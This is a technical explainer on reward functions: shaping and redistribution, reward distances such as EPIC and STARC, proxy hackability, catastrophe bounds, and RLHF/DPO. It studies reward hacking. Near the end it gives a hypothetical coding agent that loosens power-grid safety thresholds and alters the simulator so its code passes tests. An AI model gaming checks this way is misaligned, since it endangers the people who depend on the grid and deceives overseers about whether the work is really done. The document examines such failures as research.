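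Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping in which every state has the same potential. With γ = 0.5, a potential of −6 everywhere adds 3 to the reward at each step. This equivalence fails if the task can end. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues require terminal states to have potential 0 in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), which rules out a nonzero constant potential. That is why adding a constant changed the best policy for the agent that could stop.

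*Redistribution over next states* changes how the reward depends on the next state but keeps the average reward for each state and action the same. Suppose the bathroom door sticks, so an attempt to go from the kitchen to the bathroom succeeds only three times in four. Instead of giving a reward of 4 for every attempt, we could give 5 for success and 1 for failure, or 0 for success and 16 for failure. All three average 4. The last rewards only failure, but the robot can choose only whether to try the door, so the policy ranking doesn't change.

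If someone repairs the door so that it always opens, these rewards give 4, 5 and 0 for the same action. We could have made the new average any number by choosing a suitable reward for failure. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and their co-authors prove the general result that, wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that was equivalent to the true one before the change can have any expected value after it. So even if a test shows that two rewards are equivalent in one environment, they may not be equivalent in another that differs only slightly.

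A ranking of lotteries over complete histories would reveal the reward for failure, because it compares a history in which the door opens with one in which it sticks. According to the same paper, such a ranking determines the rewards for all reachable steps up to positive scaling and shaping that gives every starting state the same potential. A ranking of policies contains less information because policies produce only some of these lotteries.

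### Why no other change works

Any weighted average of two policies' visit counts is the visit count of some policy. For example, "mostly kitchen" has the same counts as choosing at random, once at the start, to follow "always switch" with probability 1/4 or "always kitchen" with probability 3/4. The uniqueness argument for lotteries therefore applies to policies, so if two reward functions rank all policies alike, the values under the second must equal k times the values under the first, plus a constant, for some positive k.

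Let D be the second reward minus k times the first. Every policy has the same value under D, so every policy is optimal for it, including one that takes every action with positive probability in every state. That policy can be optimal only if all the actions in each state are equally good under D.

Let V(s) be the best expected return from s under D. For any action in s, the average of D over next states s′ must then equal V(s) minus γ times the average of V(s′). Shaping a reward of zero with the potential −V gives the same average. The rest of D therefore averages to zero over next states, so it is redistribution.

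### When only the best policies have to agree

If we only need a proxy to have the right optimal policies, and don't care how it ranks the others, we can change the reward in many more ways. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and their co-authors describe all of them. We can choose any number Ψ(s) for each state. Every action that is optimal under the true reward then receives an average reward of Ψ(s) minus γ times the average of Ψ(s′), where s′ is the next state. Every other action can receive any average reward smaller than the same formula gives for that action.

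In the example, only "always switch" is optimal. We can set Ψ to 0 in both rooms, pay 0 for switching, and charge 1 for staying in the kitchen and 10 for staying in the bathroom:

| Policy | True value | Value under the new reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always switch | 6 | 0 |
| Always bathroom | 5 | −15 |
| Always stay | 2 | −11 |
| Always kitchen | 1 | −1.5 |

The best policy is the same under both rewards, but the other three are in reverse order. If training stopped before the robot learned to switch in both rooms, the new reward would favour "always kitchen", which the original reward ranks last.

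Training algorithms often don't find an optimal policy, so the invariance paper suggests it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of policies. Similarly, theorems about optimal policies don't by themselves cover agents that fall short of the optimum. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, first proves that optimal policies tend to seek power in a range of environments, then extends the result to many other ways of making decisions.

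The distinction also matters if we try to infer a reward from behaviour. In the example, if we watched a robot that always switches, we would learn only that switching is best. Suppose instead that the robot sometimes makes mistakes, choosing each action with probability proportional to e^(βA), where A is the action's value minus the best action's value and β is a known positive constant. We can then work out how bad each mistake is from how often the robot makes it. Skalse and colleagues prove that such behaviour determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution, which is enough to determine the whole policy ranking. But this works only if the model of mistakes is right, and Skalse and Abate find that even very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

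### Measuring the difference between rewards

Few learned rewards will match the true one exactly, so it would be useful to measure how far a learned reward is from ranking policies as the true one does. Euclidean distance between the rewards doesn't measure this. The shaped reward ranks policies the same way as the original but is 4.90 away from it, while the raised reward ranks them differently and is only 1.41 away.

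A better approach is to first *canonicalise* each reward, replacing it with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only in ways that don't matter. We then *normalise* each representative by dividing it by its size, which removes positive scaling, and measure the distance between the results.

Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance of this kind in 2020 and called it EPIC. Let m(s) be the average reward for a step from s when we draw the action and next state at random, without regard to how the environment works, and let M be the average of m over all states. EPIC replaces R(s, a, s′) by

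R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM.

This step removes potential shaping. If the two rewards then have correlation ρ, the distance between them is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 when they are perfectly correlated and 1 when they are perfectly opposed.

EPIC ignores transition probabilities, so it doesn't remove redistribution, which depends on them. The EPIC distance between two rewards can therefore be small even when they rank all policies in opposite orders. For example, take the original reward and its negative, and add 1,000 to both for choosing to stay in the kitchen and ending up in the bathroom. That never happens, so the policy rankings stay opposite. But if we draw rooms and actions uniformly, the EPIC distance is only about 0.004, because the two rewards share one huge number.

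Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that also remove redistribution. One way is to pick any policy, let V(s) be its expected return from s, and replace the reward for each action by the average of R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′) over next states. For the original reward and the policy "always stay", V is 0 in the kitchen and 4 in the bathroom. The table gives the results, using the root of the sum of squares as both the size and the distance.

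| Reward | Plain distance from original | Canonical form | Distance after all three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0, 4, 2, 2) | 0 | 0, 6, −2, 0 | 0 |
| Shaped (0, 6, −2, 0) | 4.90 | 0, 6, −2, 0 | 0 |
| Raised (0, 4, 3, 3) | 1.41 | 0, 7, −3, 0 | 0.08 |
| Negative (0, −4, −2, −2) | 9.80 | 0, −6, 2, 0 | 2 |

Every STARC distance between two rewards is zero if and only if they rank all policies alike. This follows from the theorem, because canonicalising and normalising remove exactly the three harmless changes.

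### What a small distance guarantees

The STARC paper also connects distance to regret, the true value lost by following the proxy. Let J₁ be value under the true reward, and let d be the distance between the true reward and the proxy. Suppose the proxy ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. Then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (highest J₁ − lowest J₁) × d,

where U is a constant that doesn't depend on the two rewards. There is also a lower bound. For some positive constant L, there is always a pair of policies that the proxy ranks this way and for which the loss is at least L times the same product. So a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, measured as a share of the range of true values.

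In the worst case, the raised reward ranks "always bathroom", which has a true value of 5, equal to a random policy with a true value of about 5.55. The loss of 0.55 is 11% of the range from 1 to 6, and the distance is 0.08.

EPIC also has a bound, but it uses the size of the true reward function instead of the range of true values. In the example with the impossible step, the added 1,000 makes the reward function huge without changing any policy's value, so even the worst possible loss falls within the bound. EPIC's advantage is that one distance gives a bound for every environment with the same states and actions. Skalse and his co-authors don't consider STARC's dependence on the environment a meaningful limitation, since one can estimate the distance from steps sampled in the environment where the robot will work. That is fair if the robot's future environment can be sampled, but the repaired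 door shows what can go wrong if it can't.

They call their result "essentially a complete answer" to how to measure the distance between rewards. This is true in one sense, because any two distances with both kinds of bound differ by at most constant factors. But those factors and U depend on the environment, so we can't work out the possible loss from a distance of 0.08 until we know U.

The constants also make some difference in practice. The paper compares 223 ways of measuring distance on 49,152 pairs of reward functions, in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. It checks how well each distance correlates with regret, counting only the regret from optimal policies. EPIC has a correlation of 0.778. DARD, which Blake Wulfe and colleagues proposed in 2022 and which uses transition probabilities, unlike EPIC, has a correlation of 0.782. The STARC distance in the table above,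 with a uniformly random policy in place of "always stay", reaches 0.856. Using sums of absolute values instead of squares raises this to 0.873. This choice of how to measure size matters much more for EPIC, whose correlation falls to 0.052 if one normalises and compares rewards mainly by their largest entries.

A second experiment uses a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target, with continuous positions and movements. Here one can only estimate the distance by sampling. The estimates put four alternative rewards in the expected order of distance from the true one:

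| Alternative reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a smaller reward for reaching a second target | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The first distance should be exactly zero. According to the paper, sampling noise always adds to the estimate because the method sums absolute values. The estimates can therefore help us choose the best of several proxies, but an estimate of 0.90 can't show whether a proxy is safe.

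### Which rankings a reward can express

A utility function can represent any ranking of four policies, but there may be no reward function that does, because a reward function must value each policy according to its visit counts.

For the two rooms, the visit counts in the first table imply that

2J(always kitchen) + 2J(always bathroom) = 3J(always stay) + J(always switch)

for every reward function. Both sides count staying in each room three times and each move between rooms once. Of the 24 strict rankings of the four policies, this equation rules out 12:

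- In eight rankings, "always kitchen" and "always bathroom" are both above the other two policies or both below them. One side of the equation would then be larger than the other.
- In four rankings, "always switch" lies between "always kitchen" and "always bathroom", and "always stay" lies outside them. Suppose the order from worst to best is kitchen, switch, bathroom, stay. Then the right-hand side is more than 3J(always bathroom) + J(always kitchen), which is more than the left-hand side. The other three cases work the same way.

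Each of the remaining 12 has a reward function that expresses it. The reward-hacking paper finds them by computer and lists the six that rank "always bathroom" above "always kitchen". Swapping the rooms gives the other six.

The same paper cites 2021 work by David Abel and colleagues showing that rewards of this kind cannot express every ranking of policies or of complete histories. Such rewards can still make any policy optimal. Skalse and colleagues assign a reward of 0 to every action the policy might take and −1 to every other action. If the policy doesn't randomise, it is then the only optimal one. But using this method requires already knowing the desired policy.

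The impossible rankings can be ordinary ones. Suppose the owner wants to know where to find the robot and doesn't mind which room it is in. He ranks "always kitchen" and "always bathroom" above "always stay" and "always switch", because the last two leave him guessing where the robot started. No reward for single steps can express this ranking.

His preference also conflicts with the independence axiom for lotteries. After the first step, "always stay" amounts to an even chance of the robot being in the kitchen for good or in the bathroom for good, and he likes this less than either room for certain. A reward function that treats the first step differently could still rank the four policies correctly. For example, it could give 1 for switching rooms at the first step and a total of 1 for staying put at every later step, so that his two favourites get 1.5 on average and the others get 1. But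 it would then be rewarding an initial move, which he doesn't care about.

### Axioms for rewards

To determine which preferences a reward can express, Shakerinava and colleagues start from preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are sequences of events. They assume these preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so that the expected value of a utility function u represents them, and set the utility of the empty sequence to 0. A further axiom, *memorylessness*, requires that past events not affect preferences about the future. Putting the same event e in front of two lotteries must leave their order unchanged, unless e ends the task and makes every continuation equally good.

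If e doesn't end the task, the utility of "e, then τ", where τ is any sequence, ranks lotteries over τ just as u does. It must therefore be a positive affine transformation of u:

u(e, then τ) = r(e) + γ(e)u(τ).

The constant r(e) is the reward for the event, and the positive multiplier γ(e) is its discount. Rewards arise because utilities are unique only up to the choice of zero and unit. The discount can vary from one event to another.

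To get the usual fixed discount, the paper adapts an axiom from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, which Michael Bowling and colleagues published in 2023. For γ = 0.5, it requires indifference between two lotteries, for any event e and any sequences τ₁ and τ₂:

- a 2/3 chance of e followed by τ₁, and a 1/3 chance of τ₂ alone
- a 2/3 chance of e followed by τ₂, and a 1/3 chance of τ₁ alone

Delaying a sequence by one step halves its importance, and its higher probability makes up for this. If τ₂ is the empty sequence, the indifference becomes 2/3 × u(e, then τ₁) = 2/3 × u(e) + 1/3 × u(τ₁). Multiplying by 3/2 gives u(e, then τ₁) = u(e) + 0.5u(τ₁), which is the ordinary discounted return with u(e) as the reward.

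This axiom is harder to defend than memorylessness. It requires the same discount for every event, and it is hard to see why someone with consistent preferences would have to accept that.

If we drop continuity, Hausner's theorem gives each event a list of rewards, and we compare expected returns lexicographically. Suppose a robot's owner cares first about the chance that it never falls down the stairs, and only then about cleaning. The first component of a policy's value is minus the probability of a fall. The second is the expected return from cleaning, with each reward multiplied by the probability that the robot doesn't fall afterwards. A reward of 10 followed by a 10% risk of a fall therefore counts as 9.

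In these processes, as in ordinary ones, if the discounts are below 1, some policy that never randomises and considers only the current state is best from every starting state. If we instead maximise the cleaning reward subject to a limit on the risk of a fall, the best policy may have to randomise, and it may depend on where the robot starts. Shakerinava and his co-authors trace the difference to independence, which a lexicographic ranking satisfies but a limit on risk violates.

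No single reward expresses the ranking of the owner who puts safety first or that of the owner who wants a predictable robot, but the reasons differ. The predictability owner's ranking of four policies has a utility function, but none that is linear in visit counts. If random policies offer a continuous range of both safety and cleaning, the safety-first owner's ranking of all policies has no utility function, like the patient's ranking of treatments. There are finitely many policies that don't randomise, and a large enough penalty for falling reproduces his ranking of those, though how large depends on the house.

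## Proxies that never reverse the true ranking

Ranking all policies exactly as the true reward does is a strong requirement for a proxy. A weaker one is that the proxy never reverses the true ranking. Such a proxy may rank two policies as equal when the true reward does not, but a change of policy that raises the proxy value can't lower the true value.

Skalse and colleagues study this requirement in the reward-hacking paper that the two-room robot comes from. Two reward functions are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders, so that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) but J₂(π) > J₂(π′), and *unhackable* otherwise. A pair is obviously unhackable if the two rewards are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies alike, or if one of them is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. It is less obvious whether any other pairs are unhackable.

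An unhackable proxy can differ from the true reward only over ties in how they rank policies. It can tie two policies that the true reward ranks strictly, or rank one above the other when the true reward ties them. A *simplification* is an unhackable proxy that adds at least one tie and breaks none.

### Leaving out rooms and details

Suppose a robot can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen, and its total reward is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. Skalse and colleagues compare four pairs of rewards, with the rooms in that order:

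| True reward | Proxy | Room sets in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Attic (true 1, proxy 1) against bedroom and kitchen (true 2, proxy 0) |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Kitchen (true 3, proxy 1) against attic and bedroom (true 2.5, proxy 2) |

In the first row, the set with the higher proxy value includes at least one more of the attic and bedroom than the other set. The other set can make up for this only by including the kitchen, which is worth 1, so at best the two sets are worth the same. In the third row, any two rooms are worth at least 2.5 and any single room at most 2, so a set with more rooms is always worth more.

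The third proxy is a simplification, because no two room sets tie under the true reward and the proxy gives several of them equal value. The first proxy is not a simplification, because although it gives the attic alone the same value as the bedroom and kitchen together, it splits a tie by ranking the attic and bedroom above the attic and kitchen.

Skalse and colleagues suggest that a proxy can leave out details if together they matter less than any detail it keeps. This condition is too weak when the details are rooms whose values add up. Suppose the true reward is 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 0.8 for the kitchen, and the proxy leaves out the kitchen, the least valuable room. The proxy then ranks the bedroom (1.5) above the attic and kitchen together (1), although their true values are 1.5 and 1.8. To prevent such reversals, the total value of the omitted rooms must not exceed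 the smallest positive difference between the totals of any two sets of kept rooms, which is 0.5 here.

Ignoring differences between rooms also gets riskier as the number of rooms grows. Suppose a house has eleven rooms worth 1.0, 1.1 and so on up to 2.0. A proxy that counts rooms ranks the six least valuable rooms, worth 7.5 in total, above the five most valuable, worth 9.

### When the robot can choose at random

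Both safe proxies in the table become hackable if the robot can randomise. With true reward 1, 1, 1 and proxy 1, 1, 0, cleaning only the kitchen has true value 1 and proxy value 0, while cleaning the attic half the time and otherwise nothing has 0.5 for both, so the proxy reverses the true ranking. With true reward 1, 1.5, 2 and proxy 1, 1, 1, the proxy also reverses the ranking of cleaning only the kitchen (true 2, proxy 1) and cleaning the attic always and the bedroom half the time (true 1.75, proxy 1.5).

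This always happens. If the robot can mix policies at random, two unhackable rewards must be equivalent unless one of them is trivial.

The proof starts with two unhackable, non-trivial rewards. Some policy is best under both, and we can find one by choosing, among the policies with the highest J₁, one with the highest J₂. If any other policy had a higher J₂, it would have a lower J₁, so the rewards would rank the two policies in opposite orders, which unhackability rules out. By the same argument, some policy is worst under both.

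Let m(λ) be the policy that chooses once, at the start, whether to follow the best policy (with probability λ) or the worst. As λ goes from 0 to 1, J₁(m(λ)) and J₂(m(λ)) both rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum. So for any policy π, exactly one α gives m(α) the same J₁ as π, and exactly one β gives m(β) the same J₂ as π.

Suppose α is less than β, and let δ be halfway between them. Then

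J₁(π) = J₁(m(α)) < J₁(m(δ)), but J₂(π) = J₂(m(β)) > J₂(m(δ)).

The rewards rank π and m(δ) in opposite orders, which contradicts our assumption. The case α > β is the same with the inequalities reversed. Hence α = β for every policy, and both rewards rank policies by this number, which plays the same role as the probability p in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

To follow the mixture, the robot has to remember its coin toss. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot that picks a direction in a hallway once and keeps to it behaves differently from one that picks again at every step. They therefore give a separate proof for stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. The short proof also works for the set of *all* stationary policies, because one of them has the same visit counts as the mixture, as "mostly kitchen" did in the two-room example. But a smaller set may not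 contain the mixtures that the proof needs.

### Nearly optimal and nearly deterministic policies

Considering only policies that training is likely to produce, such as those with a high proxy value, doesn't help avoid reversals if the set of these policies still contains an open set. This means that it includes some policy that takes every action with positive probability, along with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to it.

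The visit counts of these neighbouring policies extend a little way in every direction in which visit counts can vary. Value is linear in visit counts, so for each reward, the direction in which value increases fastest is the same everywhere. If this direction differs between the two rewards, moving to some neighbouring policy raises value under one reward and lowers it under the other. Unhackable, non-trivial rewards must therefore increase in the same direction, and because value is linear, they rank all policies alike, including those far away.

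For any positive ε, the set of policies whose value is within ε of the best contains an open set. If we start with an optimal policy and add a tiny chance of every other action, the value falls by less than ε, and this remains true after any further tiny change. For any δ below 1, the set of policies that take some action with probability at least δ in every state also contains an open set. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a later post about the paper, gives policies sufficiently close to a given base policy as another example.

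The two-room robot shows how reversals survive near the optimum. The true reward (0, 4, 2, 2) and the raised reward (0, 4, 3, 3) both make "always switch" the best policy. Consider two slightly careless versions of it:

| Policy | True value | Value under raised reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always switch | 6 | 7 |
| Switch, but stay in the kitchen 1% of the time | 5.967 | 6.963 |
| Switch, but stay in the bathroom 8% of the time | 5.945 | 6.973 |

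The true reward penalizes staying in the kitchen five times as much as staying in the bathroom, and the raised reward penalizes it eleven times as much. The bathroom mistake is eight times as frequent as the kitchen mistake, so the two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders. The reversal remains however rare both mistakes become, as long as the ratio of their frequencies stays at eight.

Some infinite policy sets contain no open set, and on these a proxy may or may not reverse the true ranking. Suppose policies A, B and C have true values 3, 2 and 0 and proxy values 3, 1 and 1. If we add all mixtures of B and C, the proxy is still a simplification. But if we add all mixtures of A and C, the one that follows A with probability 1/3 has true value 1 and proxy value 5/3, so the proxy ranks it above B even though B has the higher true value.

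### Finitely many policies

The result is very different for a finite set of policies, such as all those that never randomise. Every reward function then has a non-trivial unhackable partner that isn't equivalent to it, unless the policies' visit counts all lie on one line. Skalse and colleagues overlooked this exception, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects their theorem by excluding it. If there are only two policies, for example, a proxy that ranks them correctly is equivalent to the true reward, one that reverses them is hackable, and one that ties them is trivial.

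To prove the theorem for a non-trivial reward, we gradually change the reward into its negative along a path that avoids trivial rewards. Every strict ranking of two policies must become a tie before it reverses. Because there are finitely many policies, there is a first moment at which some strict ranking becomes a tie. The reward at that moment ties at least one pair of policies that the original reward ranked strictly, and it reverses no strict rankings. It may also strictly rank policies that were originally tied, so it needn't be a simplification.

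In the two-room example, the true values of "always kitchen", "always stay", "always bathroom" and "always switch" are 1, 2, 5 and 6. The reward (0, 3, 2, 1) gives them 1, 1, 3 and 5, so it ties the worst two and keeps the rest in order. No reward can tie only the middle two. If "always stay" and "always bathroom" tied, the equation linking the four values would make the value of "always kitchen" the average of the tied value and the value of "always switch". Since "always kitchen" must not rank above the tied pair, all four would have to tie.

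A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when T ≤ D − 2. Here D is the number of independent directions in which the policies' visit counts differ, and T is the number of independent directions among the visit-count differences between policies that tie under the true reward.

A simplification has to keep every existing tie, so it can't vary in any of the T directions. If only one other direction remains, we can only rescale the true reward, reverse it or make it constant. If at least two remain, we can gradually turn the reward into its negative while keeping all the existing ties, and stop at the first new tie.

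For the two rooms, D is 2. The true reward ties none of the four policies, so T is 0 and a simplification exists. After one merger T is 1, and no further simplification is possible. In their printed version, Skalse and colleagues use the number of independent visit counts instead of the number of independent differences. That gives 3 instead of 2, which would wrongly allow a second merger. Their own computer search found that tying three of the policies always ties the fourth.

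A reward is hard to simplify if it treats many different behaviours as equally good. The three-room reward 1, 1, 1 has no non-trivial simplification that scores each room separately, although it has the unhackable proxy 1, 1, 0. A simplification would have to keep the ties between single rooms, so it would give each room the same score. The reward 1, 1.5, 2 has no ties to keep, so 1, 1, 1 can simplify it.

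The later post plays down the result for finite sets because the proxies it guarantees are small changes to the true reward and "unlikely to be very helpful in practice". That is fair for the general proof, but the proxy that just counts three rooms is useful and much simpler than the true reward. However, one has to know the true reward fairly well to check that such a proxy is safe.

### Does hackable mean unsafe?

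Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so can't be safely optimised. They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. They also doubt that a reward for a narrow task can be safe, because it will be hackable with respect to people's broader values.

The first half of the conclusion is well supported. A learned reward would have to match the true policy ranking exactly to avoid being hackable, and small errors are enough to prevent an exact match. The step from "hackable" to "unsafe" is much weaker. The raised reward for the two-room robot is hackable, yet fully optimising it gives the policy with the highest true value, and the two careless policies it misranks differ in true value by only 0.02.

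Hackability also doesn't distinguish proxies that lead to reward hacking in practice from those that don't. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who hand-built proxy rewards for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five. Any of the nine proxies that was neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward was hackable, whether or not optimising it led to reward hacking.

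An unhackable proxy does not guarantee a good result. A constant reward is unhackable, but a robot trained on it gets the same reward whether or not it cleans. If the proxy gives a reward of 1 for cleaning each of two rooms and 0 for cleaning the kitchen, a robot that cleans all three can stop cleaning the kitchen without losing any proxy reward.

Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict, and they say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Their main concern is that the definition is symmetric, so it counts a pair of policies against the proxy even if training would never move from the truly better one to the worse one. If the better policy is very complex and has a low proxy value, training is unlikely to find it. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Simple policies with a low proxy value and a high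 true value are more worrying, because training may find them early. People may then come to trust the proxy before further optimisation lowers the true value.

They propose two weaker standards. An approximate version would count a reversal only if the true values differ by more than some ε, so the reversal involving the two careless policies would not count if ε were 0.1. A probabilistic version would measure how many policies the proxy misorders, but this requires assumptions about which policies are likely to come up in training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes Laidlaw and colleagues' definition as less strict. Their test is whether optimising a correlated proxy does worse than a reference policy.

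*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops a relaxed version for a related problem, in which the reward is correct but the agent plans with an inaccurate model of its environment. Reversals are again essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies, and here even a finite set doesn't guarantee an interesting exception. But the paper derives a planning horizon within which the agent can avoid reversals in the relaxed sense.

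### How much a safe objective has to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines what happens if an agent fully optimises the proxy and how bad the result is, two questions that hackability leaves open. It considers rewards that depend only on outcomes and assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

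Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best expected true value of a policy chosen without information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* is the expected true value if a fully capable agent maximises a reward function chosen without such information. This can be far worse, because the agent is competent enough to rearrange the world for an arbitrary goal. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V between the two baselines.

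Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about the true reward that a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

information in bits ≥ d/p.

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. The number d measures how far the threshold is above the primordial baseline. If q is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, then

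d = V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q)).

The division by p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. Suppose every outcome has one of L labels, and only outcomes with one randomly chosen label are attainable. The proxy must then rank a safe outcome highest within most of the L labels, so the designer has to identify roughly L safe outcomes instead of one.

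If V is 0.5 and q is 0.001, d is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A yes-or-no comparison by a human supplies at most one bit, so getting them from comparisons alone would take at least 4 billion comparisons. But 4 billion bits is only half a gigabyte, and written text also contains information about what people want, so getting that much information isn't obviously out of reach.

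For a coding agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. However, d depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. If one outcome in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough to pick one out, even if its full description takes terabytes. The requirement is prohibitive only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare or p is far smaller than one in a billion.

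The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one reveals nothing about the others. A second theorem relaxes this by dividing outcomes into groups, with rewards that are the same within a group and independent between groups. p then becomes the chance of reaching the most attainable group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p may still be tiny, because similar outcomes may be attainable in the same environments. But if "the power grid runs much as it does now" is one group, a capable agent can almost always reach it, so p is close to 1 and the minimum in the example falls to about 4 bits. The argument therefore depends mostly on how well people's values generalise from one outcome to another, which the theorems don't establish.

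Their example of a power company shows what could go wrong if the proxy generalises badly. A coding agent earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. The company could forbid either trick once it knew about it, but it can't list every such trick in advance. It could instead keep correcting the objective while the agent works, a case the theorems don't cover.

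Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can help. The agent starts with a mixture of the best uninformed policies and favours those with a higher proxy value, with a penalty for moving away from that mixture. If some of these policies are sometimes truly better than others, then for any limit on information, however small, optimising some proxy within that limit to some degree beats the contemporary value.

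The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise. The noise is equally likely to raise the proxy value of good and bad policies, so the first small step towards a higher proxy value is an improvement on average. This is compatible with Skalse and colleagues' theorem, because the proxy can still reverse the true ranking of many pairs of policies near the starting point. But the result proved here guarantees an improvement only for some proxy, not for the one a designer has. The improvement may also be tiny, and the proof gives no way to work out when to stop.

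## Rewards learned from comparisons

Developers of language models also limit how far they optimise a proxy, and they usually learn the proxy from people's comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person reads a prompt and two responses and says which is better. The developer fits a reward model to many such answers, then trains the language model to score highly on it, with a penalty for departing from the reference policy (the model before this training). People supply only an order, but the training also uses the gaps between the fitted scores.

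### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The usual way to fit the scores comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published a model of paired comparisons in 1952. It assumes that each response a has a reward r(a), and that people prefer a to b with probability

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

An option is preferred 50% of the time when the rewards are equal, 73% when its reward is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. The odds of preferring a to b are e to the power of the difference in reward, so the odds for a over c equal the odds for a over b times the odds for b over c. If people prefer a to b three times in four and b to c three times in four, both odds are 3 to 1, and the model implies odds of 9 to 1 for a over c. Rewards of 2.20, 1.10 and 0 for a, b and c fit all three. To fit the model, the developer chooses the rewards that make the recorded answers most probable.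 Adding a constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on differences in reward.

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain what the Bradley–Terry model assumes about annotators. Each response has a fixed utility, and each annotator adds a personal bias to it, then picks the response with the higher total. This gives the Bradley–Terry formula if the difference between her two biases follows a logistic distribution, and Louis Thurstone's 1927 model if it follows a normal distribution. The unit of reward therefore depends on how much annotators disagree.

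The data are also much sparser than in the model's traditional uses. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public ranking of 130 chatbots based on more than 1.7 million comparisons. A response in a reward-modelling dataset usually appears in just one comparison. If we fitted a separate reward to each response, a single win would push the gap between the two rewards towards infinity, because a larger gap always fits a win better. Developers instead use a neural network that computes the reward from the text and so pools evidence from similar responses.

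### Training with a penalty

The developer then looks for the policy π that maximises

(expected reward under π) − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy and β is the weight of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. The best policy is

π*(a) = π_ref(a) × e^(r(a)/β) / Z,

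where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, we can solve this formula for r(a) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π = π*.

Training thus multiplies the odds of a against b by e^((r(a) − r(b))/β), a factor that depends on the size of the reward gap. Suppose the reference policy gives a worse response nine times as often as a better one, and the better one has a reward advantage of 1. With β = 1, training raises the odds of the better response from 1:9 to only 2.7:9. The better response becomes more likely than the worse one only if β is below 0.46. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, prove a general condition of this kind for a training method that uses rankings of several responses. The reward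 implied by the trained policy keeps the true order, but the policy's own probabilities are guaranteed to keep it only if β is small enough to overcome the bias of the reference policy.

The reward implied by a policy π is β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)). When π is the best policy, this differs from r(a) only by a constant. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023. It substitutes this expression for the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

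### Where the order is enough

A developer can also use best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. A strictly increasing transformation of the scores never changes which response is kept.

Suppose a model gives a bad, a fair and a good response with equal probability, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The best of three draws is bad with probability 1/27, fair with probability 7/27 and good with probability 19/27, so the expected true reward is 1.67. Choosing the best draw by scores of 0, 0.1 and 2, or by scores of 0, 1.9 and 2, gives the same expected true reward.

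Sun and colleagues argue that Bradley–Terry isn't necessary because a reward model only needs *order consistency*, which means ranking responses as the true reward does. They say that a monotonic transformation of the reward won't affect the results of optimisation. Their simpler method trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response wins its comparison and uses the classifier's score as the reward. The argument is right for methods that pick the highest-scoring candidate, and they name sampling-based optimisation as one intended setting. It doesn't extend to penalised training, where the formula for the policy includes the gaps between rewards.

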